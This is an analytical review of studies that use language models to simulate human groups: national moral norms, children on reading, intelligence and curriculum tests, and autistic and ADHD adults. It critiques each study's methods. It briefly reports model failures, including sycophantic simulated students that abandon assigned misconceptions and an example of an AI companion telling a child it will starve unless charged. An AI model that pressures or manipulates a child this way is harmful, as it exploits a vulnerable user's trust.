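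The default answers of newer models also resemble American norms only in a limited sense. Eriksson and colleagues had four models rate 150 scenarios without naming a society. Three models' default ratings were closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth's were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But when the researchers compared the default ratings with people's survey answers, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies. The models reproduced their own version of American norms, which differs from the norms Americans reported.

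The WEIRD and idiosyncratic accounts are therefore both partly right, and they suggest different remedies. More text and ratings from Ethiopia might reduce a tilt toward Western answers, but they would do less about near-total condemnation of fare dodging if that comes from training an assistant to give upright answers. Researchers can distinguish the two problems by comparing a model's distance from its nearest country with the usual distance between neighboring countries. A ranking of countries by similarity can't distinguish them, because some country will rank first even if the model is far from all of them.

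### Describing norms and endorsing them

Making models less WEIRD may not be an improvement if it also makes them more likely to endorse discrimination. Zhou and colleagues asked five models World Values Survey questions and had three language models judge whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They report that BLOOM and Qwen, the models least aligned with WEIRD countries, gave answers that were more culturally varied but 2 to 4 percent more likely to violate human rights. BLOOM, for example, agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man.

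The gap of about two to four percentage points holds only in comparison with GPT-4. The judges found violations in 11.9 percent of GPT-4's answers, 14.0 percent of Qwen's and 15.6 percent of BLOOM's. But the rate for GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD of the five models according to the study, was 13.9 percent, almost the same as Qwen's. Llama-3, which was also fairly WEIRD, had 14.7 percent. GPT-4's lower rate may be due to more thorough post-training. Because the five models differ in many ways, the figures can't show that cultural variety causes the violations.

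The judging adds further uncertainty. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM judged the answers, including their own. Their majority verdicts matched human ones for 91 percent of 150 sampled answers, which is good, but a 9 percent error rate is large compared with differences of 2 to 4 points. One answer they counted as a violation was that authorities "fairly often" prevent opposition candidates from running in "this country's elections". Describing this practice doesn't violate anyone's rights, and the description is accurate for some countries.

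This example shows why it matters whether a model describes a norm or endorses it. Zhou and colleagues' prompt asked for "my answer" and named no country, so agreeing with a sexist statement was a form of endorsement. Estimating how people in a particular country would answer is a different task. In the survey, 91 percent of New Zealanders said a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23 percent of people in Tajikistan. A model that simulates the Tajik sample should give that answer a probability of about 23 percent. If it gave 91 percent, it would hide a problem that a charity working against domestic violence needs to know about. But if a man in Tajikistan asks a chatbot whether he may hit his wife, the survey result is no reason for it to say yes.

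An accurate description also includes the people who disagree. Nearly a quarter of the Tajik respondents rejected wife-beating without exception, so a model that presented the majority's view as "what Tajiks believe" would misrepresent them. A chatbot that infers a user's nationality and adapts its moral advice to match could misrepresent the user in the same way, since the user may be one of the dissenters.

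One score can't measure both how well a model describes people's moral views and how well it gives moral advice. GPT-4o-mini's near-total condemnation of bribery is a fault in a simulated participant, because real people are more lenient, but most people would want it in an assistant that advises officials. Researchers can score descriptions against surveys, but to score advice they have to choose and defend a moral standard, which they can't derive from survey data alone.

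## Can a language model think like a child when asked to?

Asking a language model to answer as a child changes its wording more reliably than its thinking. Strong models told to act as schoolchildren have usually still scored far above real pupils, and one weaker model did little better than random guessing. Researchers have brought models closer to children by limiting what the models can remember or use. Even then, the models tend to get different questions wrong than children do.

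### Children's mistakes have a pattern

In a well-known experiment from the early 1980s, children heard a story about a boy called Maxi, whose chocolate is in a blue cupboard. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. The children had to point to where Maxi would look. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi doesn't know about the move. None of the 3- and 4-year-olds got this right, compared with 57 percent of 4- to 6-year-olds and 86 percent of 6- to 9-year-olds, according to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026).

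Someone guessing between two cupboards would be right about half the time, so the youngest children weren't guessing. They seem to have answered from what they knew themselves. A model that imitated a three-year-old by making random errors would do too well on this question and too badly on questions that three-year-olds find easy.

Children also differ from adults in memory and strategy. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) cites estimates that adults can hold about four items in mind at once and 10- and 11-year-olds at most that many. In a reading test, some children read the text once and answer from memory, while others go back and search for each answer.

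Balog and Bakken compared language models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 on questions about short texts. The pupils used as the benchmark got 68.7 percent right. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 97.4 percent right when told to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might make mistakes.

Lowering a model's score does not necessarily make it more like a child. When the researchers changed randomly chosen correct answers to wrong ones until the average score matched the pupils', the difficulty of each question for the simulated pupils had almost no correlation with its difficulty for the real pupils. Between two separate groups of real pupils, that correlation was 0.90.

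The researchers then tried limiting the model's memory by having it read the text and write down at most four facts, then removing the text before asking the question. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, this cut the gap between simulated and real average scores from 28.5 to 3.1 percentage points, and for GPT-5.4 from 28.7 to 12.9. But the correlation for question difficulty was only 0.30 for Flash-Lite and 0.22 for GPT-5.4.

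In another version, the model saw the question first and picked out two relevant facts. The best correlation rose to 0.46, but average scores stayed far too high. Even random guessing reached 0.41, probably because questions with several boxes to tick are hard for both guessers and pupils. The memory limit worked about as well when the model kept random facts instead of important ones, so the benefit came from giving the model less information. There is no sign that it remembered what a child would.

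### A children's intelligence test for AI

In 2023, Kosoy and colleagues gave Google's LaMDA model tasks from developmental psychology to compare its abilities with children's. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether models could perform at a requested age. Its benchmark, ChildAgentEval, has ten tasks modelled on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children. Three are verbal, such as defining words, and three involve visual reasoning, such as completing a pattern. Two test memory for sequences of digits and letters, and two test speed. The model has to click and type in a browser, as a child would.

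The researchers tested six models at target ages of 7, 10, 13 and 16. In one condition, the prompt gave only the age. In the other, they added constraints derived from real children's language. The scores below are shares of the maximum possible points.

| Model | Told only its age (7, 10, 13, 16) | With constraints (7, 10, 13, 16) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53, 0.49, 0.46, 0.52 | 0.41, 0.42, 0.49, 0.50 |
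| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37, 0.48, 0.44, 0.39 | 0.32, 0.38, 0.45, 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.46, 0.47, 0.46, 0.44 | 0.36, 0.45, 0.47, 0.48 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.31, 0.31, 0.28, 0.31 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.33, 0.37 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (open-weight) | 0.32, 0.34, 0.29, 0.30 | 0.23, 0.23, 0.24, 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 0.28, 0.29, 0.27, 0.25 | 0.23, 0.25, 0.27, 0.27 |

When told only what age to play, GPT-5.4 did slightly better as a 7-year-old than as a 16-year-old, and it got perfect scores on both memory tasks at every age. Adding participants' ages to the Psych-201 transcripts had also made little difference.

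#### How the constraints work

Shen and colleagues call their method skill distillation. They collected speech and writing by people aged 6 to 17, mostly conversation and storytelling for the younger ages, and classroom discussion, interviews and school writing for the older ones. They removed what adults had said and sorted the rest into four age bands. They then used software to measure features of each band's language, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary, how concrete the words were and how often people gave causes or conditions.

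The researchers gave GPT-5.4 these statistics and samples of the text, and it wrote a "skill card" for each age band. Each card describes the vocabulary to expect at that age, how many steps of reasoning a child can manage, and the child's preferred strategies and likely mistakes.

Five filters use the card to limit the model taking the test. The first simplifies its vocabulary and grammar. The second hides some of what the model saw on earlier pages or adds errors to it, and the third shortens its reasoning. The fourth makes younger simulated children easy to mislead with visual cues such as height. The fifth restricts how simulated children explain social rules, so that a young child speaks only from a personal viewpoint while an adolescent can refer to institutions.

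Nearly all the source material is language. A transcript of a six-year-old telling a story shows her vocabulary but not how many digits she can repeat. GPT-5.4 probably filled in the limits on a child's memory and reasoning from other material, much of it written by adults about children.

#### How childlike were the results?

With the constraints, no model's total score fell from one age to the next. Four different scores would be in rising order by chance only one time in 24, so the same pattern in several models suggests that the constraints made scores rise with age. But the increases were small. From age 7 to 16, GPT-5.4 gained 0.09 and the three other proprietary models gained 0.12 or 0.13, while the two open-weight models, which anyone can download, gained only 0.04 and 0.05. Shen and colleagues think the open-weight models were less able to follow the constraints. Each score also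 comes from a single run, so a difference as small as the 0.01 between GPT-5.4's scores at 7 and 10 may be due to chance.

Most of GPT-5.4's improvement with age was in the verbal tasks, where its combined score rose from 0.64 to 0.84. Its sentences also became more complex. Shen and colleagues take these changes as evidence that the method reproduces cognitive development, but the filters included instructions to use simpler language at younger ages, so the changes may only show that the model followed them. The memory filter had almost no effect on GPT-5.4, which still scored at least 0.97 on both memory tasks at every age. It worked better on Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose score for repeating digits rose from 0.47 at age 7 to 1.00 at 16.

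The researchers also converted scores using the Wechsler test's norms, which set the average child's score at 100 at every age, with a standard deviation of 15. As a constrained 16-year-old, GPT-5.4 scored 101 overall, almost exactly average. But it scored 139 for verbal ability, 167 for memory, and 52 for both visual reasoning and speed. Few if any real teenagers have such uneven scores. As a 7-year-old, it scored 121 overall, so it also improved less between 7 and 16 than real children do.

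These converted scores are themselves doubtful. GPT-5.4's memory score at a target age of 7 was equivalent to 180, which about one child in 20 million would reach if scores followed a bell curve. No test publisher could test enough children to set such a norm directly. The norms also come from children who worked with a human examiner and, in one task, arranged real blocks. ChildAgentEval replaces the blocks with numbered choices on a web page, and its speed scores depend partly on how quickly the AI company's servers respond. The scores are more useful for comparing a model with itself at different target ages than for comparing it with children.

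### Simulated pupils

Realistic simulated children could help developers of school tests and tutoring software find out how hard a new question is. Trying questions out on real pupils is slow and expensive.

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave 11 models 489 multiple-choice questions from the main US national school assessment, for grades 4, 8 and 12. They placed models and pupils on one scale with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

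*P*(correct) = e^(θ − *b*)/(1 + e^(θ − *b*)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. The average pupil has an ability of 0. A test-taker at the 99th percentile has an ability of about 2.3, and therefore a 91 percent chance of answering a question that the average pupil has a 50 percent chance of answering.

When the prompt didn't mention a grade, the strongest models mostly ranked between the 95th and 99th percentiles, though they were nearer the 85th in grade 12 reading. Some barely changed when told to answer as an average pupil. OpenAI's o3-mini stayed at or above the 98th percentile in mathematics in all three grades. Qwen2.5-7B dropped too far, from the 98th to the 5th percentile in grade 4 reading, where random guessing would rank at the 4th. GPT-3.5 Turbo came close to the average pupil in grade 4 mathematics, at the 45th percentile, but fell to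 the 12th in grade 8. No combination of model and prompt came close to the average pupil across both subjects and all grades.

A realistic simulated class has to match the variation among real pupils as well as their average. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, simulated 536 middle-school pupils taking a 15-question test on subtracting fractions. On a scale where real pupils' ability had a standard deviation of 1.00, the simulated pupils' was below 0.45 in seven of eight model configurations, and only 0.03 in one of those. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.96, but its 536 simulated pupils produced only five different patterns of right and wrong answers, compared with 267 among the real pupils.

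The researchers got better results by listing which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, each simulated pupil had mastered. Gemini 3.1 Pro then produced 133 different sets of answers. For another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, the correlation between the simulated and real rankings of question difficulty rose from 0.24 to 0.86. This is useful for test developers, but it doesn't require knowledge of what children are like, because experts had already identified the skills the test required and the model only had to work out how a pupil with given skills would answer. When the researchers also matched the mix of skills to the real class, the correlation rose to 0.90, but this step used the real pupils' answers.

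A model simulating a pupil must also withhold knowledge the pupil lacks. *The Imperfect Learner* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by telling models that a pupil had learned seven science concepts but not an eighth, then asking about the eighth, sometimes with trick questions. Qwen3-8B revealed knowledge the pupil was not supposed to have in 51 percent of its answers, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did so in about 11 percent.

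Small amounts of knowledge from later grades may add up over a school year. When GPT-4o played a first-grader taking science lessons, it picked up so much later material that it covered 179 percent of the first-grade curriculum. The researchers then added a memory system that recorded each lesson, let unused concepts fade and listed what the pupil could not yet know. With this system, coverage in grades 1 to 5 stayed between 77 and 92 percent. They compared the simulated pupils with a curriculum and used another language model to judge the answers, so the result shows that a model can keep to a syllabus. Real first-graders' knowledge may differ from the syllabus, since they may know a lot about dinosaurs, for example, and have forgotten last week's lesson on light.

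Children's misconceptions can also survive correction. A pupil who thinks 1/8 is larger than 1/4 because 8 is larger than 4 may agree with the teacher and make the same mistake on the next question. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports that simulated students tend to abandon an assigned misconception at any sign that they are wrong, and then work out the answer from the model's own knowledge. A tutoring program tested on such students would seem to teach very well. *StudentSim* (2026) cites a study in which instructors found simulated students too attentive, too sophisticated in their language and emotionally flat.

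### Do newer models sound more mature?

The psychologist Robert Kegan described development as a series of stages in how people make sense of their experience. At stage 2, people focus on their own needs and concrete interests. At stage 3, they rely on relationships and others' expectations, and at stage 4, on a value system of their own. At stage 5, they can weigh several such systems against one another. Most adults are at stage 3 or 4.

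Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco (2026), in *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs*, asked 29 models to complete 20 sentences, such as "When a promise is broken...", without giving them a persona. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the responses, placing GPT-3.5 Turbo at stage 2 and most current leading models between stage 4 and the transition to stage 5. Ratings rose with release date. Leading models averaged 3.97, and smaller, faster ones averaged 3.55. A group of 83 adults completed the same sentences, and human raters gave them an average of 3.62.

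The comparison with adults mixes two kinds of rater, because only language models rated the models' sentences, while humans rated the adults' answers. When language models rated the adults' answers too, they matched the human ratings exactly in 46 percent of cases and came within half a stage in 83 percent. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that verbal ability affects the ratings, so newer models may score higher partly because they write more fluently. They say the ratings describe the text, and they do not claim that models pass through human stages.

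The study did not ask models to write as children. But if newer models sound more mature by default, a prompt for a child's voice has to move them further from their usual style. That could help explain why more capable models have not been better at simulating children. In Balog and Bakken's reading test, two Gemini models were told to act as fifth-graders, and the more capable one was further from the pupils' average.

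### Simulated children in safety tests

Researchers also use simulated children to test whether AI products are safe, since it would be wrong to deliberately expose real children to harmful conversations. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, June 2026) examined chatbots designed for an ongoing personal relationship. One language model played a user, one of six others played the companion, and GPT-4.1 scored the companion's replies from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent). The simulated users belonged to four age groups, the youngest aged 3–6 and the oldest 19–29.

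Each simulated user had psychological traits, such as separation anxiety, with values from 0 to 1. After each simulated day, a language model adjusted these values by up to 0.2 based on the conversation. Another step turned the new values into an inner monologue that guided what the user said next. The study simulated 432 relationships between a user and a companion, each lasting 30 days. In many of them, the companion's average safety score fell below its first-day level, which a short test would have missed.

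Besides putting an age in the prompt, the researchers had experts screen candidate models for each age group. The experts judged whether the language fitted the age, the behavior was plausible, the speaker expressed the intended psychological state and the model stayed in character. They chose GPT-4o for ages 3–6 and 19–29, Alibaba's Qwen-Max for 7–13 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick for 14–18.

The researchers report no scores from this screening and no comparison with recordings of real children. Experts can probably tell when a line is too grown-up for a five-year-old, but it is harder to notice that the speaker remembers too much or understands explanations too well, the kinds of fault that ChildAgentEval and the pupil studies found. The researchers also checked GPT-4.1's scores against three experts' ratings of 100 conversations and found substantial agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.79, where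 1 is perfect). This supports the scoring of the companions' replies but is little evidence of whether the simulated children were realistic.

For some purposes, it matters little whether a simulated child is realistic. The study's scoring guide gives the example of a companion telling a child that the companion will starve if nobody charges it. If a company's product says this to a simulated four-year-old, the company should fix the product, even if the simulation is unconvincing.

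A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one. Suppose a simulated four-year-old offers her toy a hamburger, and the toy explains that it is a robot and doesn't eat. If the model playing the child immediately stops believing that the toy eats, as simulated students often drop their misconceptions, the toy appears to have corrected her. A real child might nod, then ask at bedtime whether the toy is hungry. The test would then overstate how safe the toy is.

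Comparisons between age groups need the most caution. Average safety was lowest for ages 19–29, at 2.64, and ages 3–6, at 2.91, while the two groups in between both scored about 3.17. The researchers explain this pattern with developmental psychology, citing, for example, young children's difficulty in telling machines from living things. But they had also used developmental theory to write the personas and choose the risks, so some of the agreement with the theory comes from the study's design. GPT-4o also played the two lowest-scoring age groups but not the other two, and the companions' product personas and the risks scored differed by age. Rerunning the trials with one model playing all four age groups would show how much of the pattern comes from the choice of model.

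## How do language models represent autistic and other neurodivergent people?

When researchers labeled one character in a simulated group as autistic, a small language model portrayed that character as someone the others had to support and make allowances for. A second experiment, on how models write in an autistic person's voice, supports weaker conclusions than the paper draws. Models can fill in ADHD and autism questionnaires fairly well for real people who have described themselves at length, but this doesn't show that they could predict how those people would perform a task.

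Whether a portrayal of autism is biased depends partly on why autistic people have difficulties with others, and psychologists disagree about this.

### Two accounts of misunderstanding

Clinicians define autism partly by lifelong difficulties with social communication. The deficit view is that these difficulties arise within the autistic person. An influential version of this view is that autistic people have a weak theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Researchers use the story of Maxi's chocolate to test this ability in children.

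*The meaning of significant mean group differences for biomarker discovery* compares several areas of autism research and reports the largest average differences between autistic and non-autistic people on theory-of-mind tasks, with Cohen's *d* of 0.8 to 1.1. If scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen autistic person would score lower than a randomly chosen non-autistic person 71 to 78 percent of the time. The autistic person would score higher the other 22 to 29 percent of the time, so the results don't show that all autistic people lack theory of mind.

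Theory-of-mind tests may not measure a single ability. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, argue that some original findings failed to replicate, that scores on different theory-of-mind tasks are unrelated to one another, and that the scores do not account for autistic traits or empathy. *Judging meaning* reports relatively subtle differences between autistic and non-autistic adults on most of its communication tests. Scores on tests of grammar were associated with scores on tests of social understanding, so a specific difficulty understanding other minds is unlikely to explain the results.

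The autistic sociologist Damian Milton proposed a different account in *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (2012), which describes a "double empathy problem" between people who experience the world differently. An autistic person and a non-autistic colleague may misread each other, so the problem belongs to their interaction rather than to either person. Milton adds that many autistic people may understand non-autistic society better than the reverse, because they have to live in it, while most non-autistic people have no pressing need to understand them.

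Some later findings fit the double empathy account. According to *Communication in Autistic Adults*, pairs of non-autistic people feel more rapport when they look at each other and signal attention in small ways, such as nodding, while pairs of autistic people feel more rapport when they do less of this. Someone who looks away may therefore seem cold to a non-autistic partner but friendly to an autistic one. Other findings fit less well. In a study described in *Do you feel me?*, non-autistic people were worse at recognizing emotions in photographs of autistic faces than of non-autistic faces. Autistic people were equally poor at reading the autistic faces, although we would expect them to do better under the double empathy account.

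The most direct test used a version of the game Telephone, in which one person hears a story and retells it to a second, who retells it to a third, and so on. In an early study of 72 people, chains that mixed autistic and non-autistic people lost details faster than chains made up of only one group. Crompton, Foster and colleagues repeated the experiment with 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, after publishing their predictions. In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025), they reported no significant overall difference between autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains for either a story or a factual passage.

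This result fits neither account well. Autistic people passed information to each other about as accurately as non-autistic people did, which a general communication deficit would not predict. But chains that mixed the two groups did no worse than the others, contrary to the double empathy account. Autistic chains lost details of the fictional story somewhat faster than non-autistic chains, which is one small sign of an autistic disadvantage. Rapport was highest in non-autistic chains, where people retelling a passage rated it 36 points higher on a 500-point scale than in mixed chains and 33 points higher than in autistic chains. The task was much simpler than a real conversation, in which both people talk and either can take offense.

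Researchers also dispute whether double empathy is clear enough to test. *The double empathy problem* (2024), a critique in *Psychological Review*, calls it "poorly conceptualized" and argues that researchers confuse it with other ideas. In *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us?*, published in The Conversation, the same critics add that the research has focused on autism and neglected other differences that affect empathy, such as gender. Bollen and van Grunsven (2025) reply in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* that the idea is an urgently needed alternative to fallacies and injustices in mainstream autism research.

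Under both accounts, an autistic and a non-autistic person will often find each other difficult, so a model that portrays such difficulty is not necessarily biased. The accounts differ on whose behavior causes the difficulty and on whether two autistic people would have the same trouble together. A model's portrayal is therefore closer to the deficit view if it gives only the autistic person needs and shortcomings.

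### Four students and a group assignment

In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play four college students who had to agree on a topic and finish an assignment by five o'clock. They labeled one student autistic in each run by adding the word to a list of traits such as "curious" and "determined", and the other three students knew about the label. Each student was the autistic one in 30 runs, for a total of 120.

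The students moved around a virtual dormitory and could start a conversation when two came close together. After each conversation, the researchers interviewed both speakers by asking the model to answer as each of them. They first asked whether the speaker had encountered specific difficulties with the other student. Non-autistic students reported difficulties in 58 percent of conversations with an autistic partner and 43 percent of those with a non-autistic one.

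Further questions asked about autism directly.

| Question about the conversation partner | Non-autistic student answering | Autistic student answering |
|---|---|---|
| Did you treat your partner differently because your partner is (or is not) autistic? | 77% yes | 39% yes |
| Did you have difficulties because your partner is (or is not) autistic? | 35% yes | 76% yes |

In the model's explanations, non-autistic students checked on the autistic student's progress, broke down complex ideas and showed patience, while autistic students felt overwhelmed, missed social cues and were grateful for help. In one explanation, a supportive approach was "often necessary when communicating with someone on the autism spectrum". Park and colleagues conclude that the model treats autistic people as socially dependent.

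The interviews probably encouraged this by asking whether Maria treated Ayesha differently because of Ayesha's autism, and if so how, which invites the model to invent a difference. The 15-point gap on the first question is better evidence because that question did not mention autism. But the researchers tried no other label. If "left-handed" or "recently arrived from Canada" had also raised reported difficulties by 15 points, the result would reflect how the model treats any student the prompt singles out.

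The wording may also explain an apparent contradiction in the answers. Non-autistic students usually said they had treated the autistic student differently, yet autistic students rated how differently others treated them at only 2.2 out of 10. Their scale described a 10 as treatment that was significantly different and "discriminatory towards autism", so a student who received extra help could reasonably give a low rating.

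In one run, the model wrote that neurotypical people can misinterpret or overlook Maria's need for clarity, which is close to Milton's point. But Park and colleagues found that the model attributed no comparable needs to the non-autistic students. For example, it did not write that someone who relies on hints might need an autistic colleague's patience. This asymmetry is the strongest evidence that the model leans toward the deficit view.

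The simulation could not test the two accounts' main disagreement because no run had more than one autistic student. The researchers could test it by adding the label to a second student. A simulation in which the two autistic students worked together easily would portray a mismatch between different kinds of people, while one in which they had twice as much trouble would portray a deficit.

The experiment measures how one model, which OpenAI has since superseded, portrays students. It doesn't compare the simulated students with real ones, so it can't show how accurately the model would predict a real autistic student's behavior. It also doesn't show how the model would treat an autistic user who asked for help with an assignment.

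### Rewriting Reddit posts

Rizvi and colleagues tested whether models can write in an autistic person's voice. They took 2,120 sentences from Reddit and asked models to rewrite each one twice without changing its meaning, once as an autistic person addressing other autistic people and once as a neurotypical person addressing other neurotypical people. Comparing two versions is useful because a model may change a sentence simply because it was asked for a rewrite, so only differences between the versions could be due to the persona.

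The researchers started with ten models but excluded three from this comparison, mostly because they could not do the task. The smallest, for example, made up content in over 90 percent of cases. The other seven produced 13,274 pairs in which both rewrites were usable. The researchers measured how many words each rewrite shared with the original:

overlap = 2 × shared words/(words in original + words in rewrite).

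Two 20-word sentences with ten words in common would score 0.5. On average, the neurotypical versions scored 0.019 higher than the autistic ones, a difference of about four tenths of a word in a 20-word sentence. With so many pairs, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a reader would hardly notice it. The two versions did not differ significantly in how well they preserved the original's meaning.

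An average this small could come from a single model. If all seven models counted equally in the average, a gap of 0.13 in one and none in the others would produce it. That model could be Mistral NeMo, since the paper states that it often wrote only the words "Rewritten Sentence:" for the autistic version but gave a normal paraphrase for the neurotypical one. However, the paper also reports that Mistral NeMo's two versions were very similar, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 means identical. An empty label and a normal paraphrase should score lower than that. The high score would make more sense if the model had often left out the text in both versions.

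Other models wrote headings or described what they were about to do. Some of this may have come from the prompts, which told the models to save the results in a spreadsheet file, since words such as "excel" appeared in the output. This makes the other measurements hard to interpret. For example, both versions were more positive in tone than the originals, but this could have happened because the models made the posts more cheerful or because they replaced angry sentences with neutral headings.

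#### Did alignment training cause the difference?

Rizvi and colleagues conclude that alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make models safe and agreeable, causes models to fail at the autistic voice. Their experiment can't establish this because they did not compare any model before and after alignment training. The models also differed in size, developer and training data, and the seven that supplied the pairs had at most 14 billion parameters.

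Two of the models were "uncensored", or retrained to refuse less. One of them, Dolphin Mistral, was the only model that gave the two personas clearly different content, but it did so by inventing stereotyped material for each audience. Removing the safety training evidently did not give it a faithful autistic voice, which counts against a simple version of the claim.

A better test would use matched pairs of base and post-trained models, as Binz and colleagues did for psychology experiments. Researchers could collect posts by people who say they are autistic and by people who say they are not, and measure the probability each model gives to the posts. If post-training lowered the probability of the first group's posts more than the second's, it would be reasonable to blame post-training. This method would also avoid the empty labels and headings, since the models would not have to write anything.

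#### Who wrote the original sentences?

Rizvi and colleagues call the original sentences autistic discourse, but their source does not support that description. The sentences come from a dataset that *AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024) introduced for training software to detect hostility toward autistic people. The researchers searched Reddit for terms such as "autis*", "aspergers" and "disabilit*" and collected 2,400 sentences from 192 forums. This search found text about autism, regardless of whether the writer was autistic.

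Many of the writers were probably autistic. The two largest sources, with 204 sentences between them, were forums called Aspergers and Autism. The third largest was a general forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers did not verify which writers were autistic, and they describe one sentence that was hard to classify because they did not know whether its writer was. Annotators also judged about 10 percent of the sentences to be ableist, meaning that they devalue autistic people, but either autistic or non-autistic people could have written these.

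Without knowing who wrote each original sentence, we can't tell whether the word-overlap gap shows distortion or appropriate adaptation. For example, if a non-autistic father wrote a post complaining about his son's routines, a good rewrite in an autistic person's voice should change more of his words than a rewrite in a neurotypical voice.

The paper's most useful evidence about understanding comes from a much smaller comparison of the models' reasoning with that of two autistic adults who discussed 15 contested sentences. One sentence was "Was autism speak good back in the day". The two adults recognized a reference to Autism Speaks, an organization that many autistic people criticize, and saw a sincere question about its history. Mistral NeMo interpreted it as referring to the way autistic people talk. Another model labeled as ableist a person's affectionate story about their mother's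 refusal to accept their autism.

Fifteen sentences are too few to show how often models make such mistakes, and larger models might well recognize Autism Speaks. But the examples show that a model can interpret autism-related terms correctly and still misidentify what a community is talking about.

### Filling in a questionnaire for someone

Chiappone, Marocco and Milano (2026), in *Large Language Models as simulative agents for neurodivergent adult psychometric profiles*, gave models much more information than a label. They recruited 26 Italian adults aged 21 to 36, mainly through universities and social media. Each person spent about half an hour typing answers to 29 open questions and also completed two questionnaires on ADHD and two on autism.

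The researchers gave each interview, along with the person's age and sex, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They asked each model what kind of person the interview suggested, then told it to fill in the questionnaires as that person. In the table, error is the average distance between the simulated and real answers, as a share of the scale's range.

| Questionnaire | GPT-4o's error | Qwen3's error | Error of random answers | GPT-4o's exact matches | Exact matches by random answers |
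|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS (ADHD) | 20% | 21% | 42% | 42% | 18% |
| BAARS-IV (ADHD) | 20% | 21% | 43% | 49% | 27% |
| RAADS-R (autism) | 28% | 33% | 46% | 49% | 27% |
| AQ (autism) | 33% | 37% | 50% | 67% | 50% |

On the first three questionnaires, real and simulated participants' average total scores did not differ significantly. With only 26 people, a fairly large difference could have gone undetected. On the AQ, Qwen3 exaggerated autistic traits in social skill, communication and imagination. Neither model clearly beat random answers on attention to detail, where GPT-4o matched 51 percent of people's answers and random answers matched 54 percent.

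Random answers are a weak baseline for the ASRS, on which people rate how often something happens from 0 (never) to 4 (very often). If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, random answers would be off by 1.6 points on average, and always answering 2 would be off by only 1.2. GPT-4o was off by 0.8, so it used the interviews. But Chiappone and colleagues did not compare it with a rule that predicts the other participants' average answer to each question. In Ahn and colleagues' survey data, that rule slightly outperformed language models.

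#### How much did the interview reveal?

The researchers meant to keep the interview separate from the questionnaires, but both cover the same symptoms. The ASRS has 18 items based on the official criteria for ADHD, which concern inattention, hyperactivity and impulsiveness. The interview asks whether people get distracted, feel a constant need to move or interrupt others. It also asks about taking jokes literally and sensitivity to sounds and lights, which are common topics in autism assessments. If someone writes that she can't sit through a film without getting up, a model needs little understanding of ADHD to answer "often" to a question about restlessness.

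Turning a rambling answer into a number still takes some skill, and GPT-4o did so fairly consistently. When the researchers repeated the simulation, it gave the same answer 77 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the questionnaire. The RAADS-R also covers whether each trait was present before the age of 16, which the interview did not. Chiappone and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o inferred a plausible childhood. A simpler possibility is that it treated current traits as lifelong, which they often are in autism.

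To test how much the models could infer, researchers could interview people about something else, such as their work or life story, as others have done when simulating members of the general public. They could also remove the interview answers about restlessness and check whether the models could still predict it from the other answers.

#### Which participants were neurodivergent?

The researchers asked participants whether they had a diagnosis, but did not report how many did in their description of the sample. They divided people by questionnaire scores instead, because many neurodivergent adults have never been assessed. Eleven of the 26 scored above the 95th percentile on at least three of the four questionnaires, so strong traits were far more common in this group than in the general population.

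GPT-4o's errors were larger for these high scorers on two questionnaires. The average error on the RAADS-R was 1.02 points for high scorers and 0.73 for the others, and on the BAARS-IV it was 0.74 and 0.52. The two groups' errors differed little on the other two questionnaires. The researchers suggest that strong neurodivergent traits may be rarer or more varied in the training data. But low scorers may also be easier to predict, because a model that guesses "never" will rarely be wrong about someone who gives that answer to nearly every question.

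Because the study grouped people by their scores, it also cannot show whether a model can tell ADHD from autism, which was one of its aims. It used two questionnaires for each condition, so anyone who scored high on three of the four must have scored high on at least one for ADHD and one for autism. The high-scoring group therefore included nobody with strong traits of only one condition. To test the distinction, researchers would need to recruit people with only ADHD and people with only autism, and check whether the model gave each group the right profile.

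### From descriptions to performance

None of these three experiments compared a model with neurodivergent people doing a task. A questionnaire records how people describe themselves, which can differ from how they perform. *Judging meaning* notes that autistic people can do reasonably well on tests of social reasoning while having substantial difficulties in everyday life. A model might therefore predict someone's questionnaire answers correctly but their test results incorrectly, or the reverse.

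For ADHD, a useful test would measure when people make errors as well as how many they make. Suppose two people each miss 10 of 100 signals on a screen, one at scattered moments and the other during a single minute of daydreaming. A model told to imitate the second person could spread the errors evenly and get the total right without reproducing the lapse of attention.

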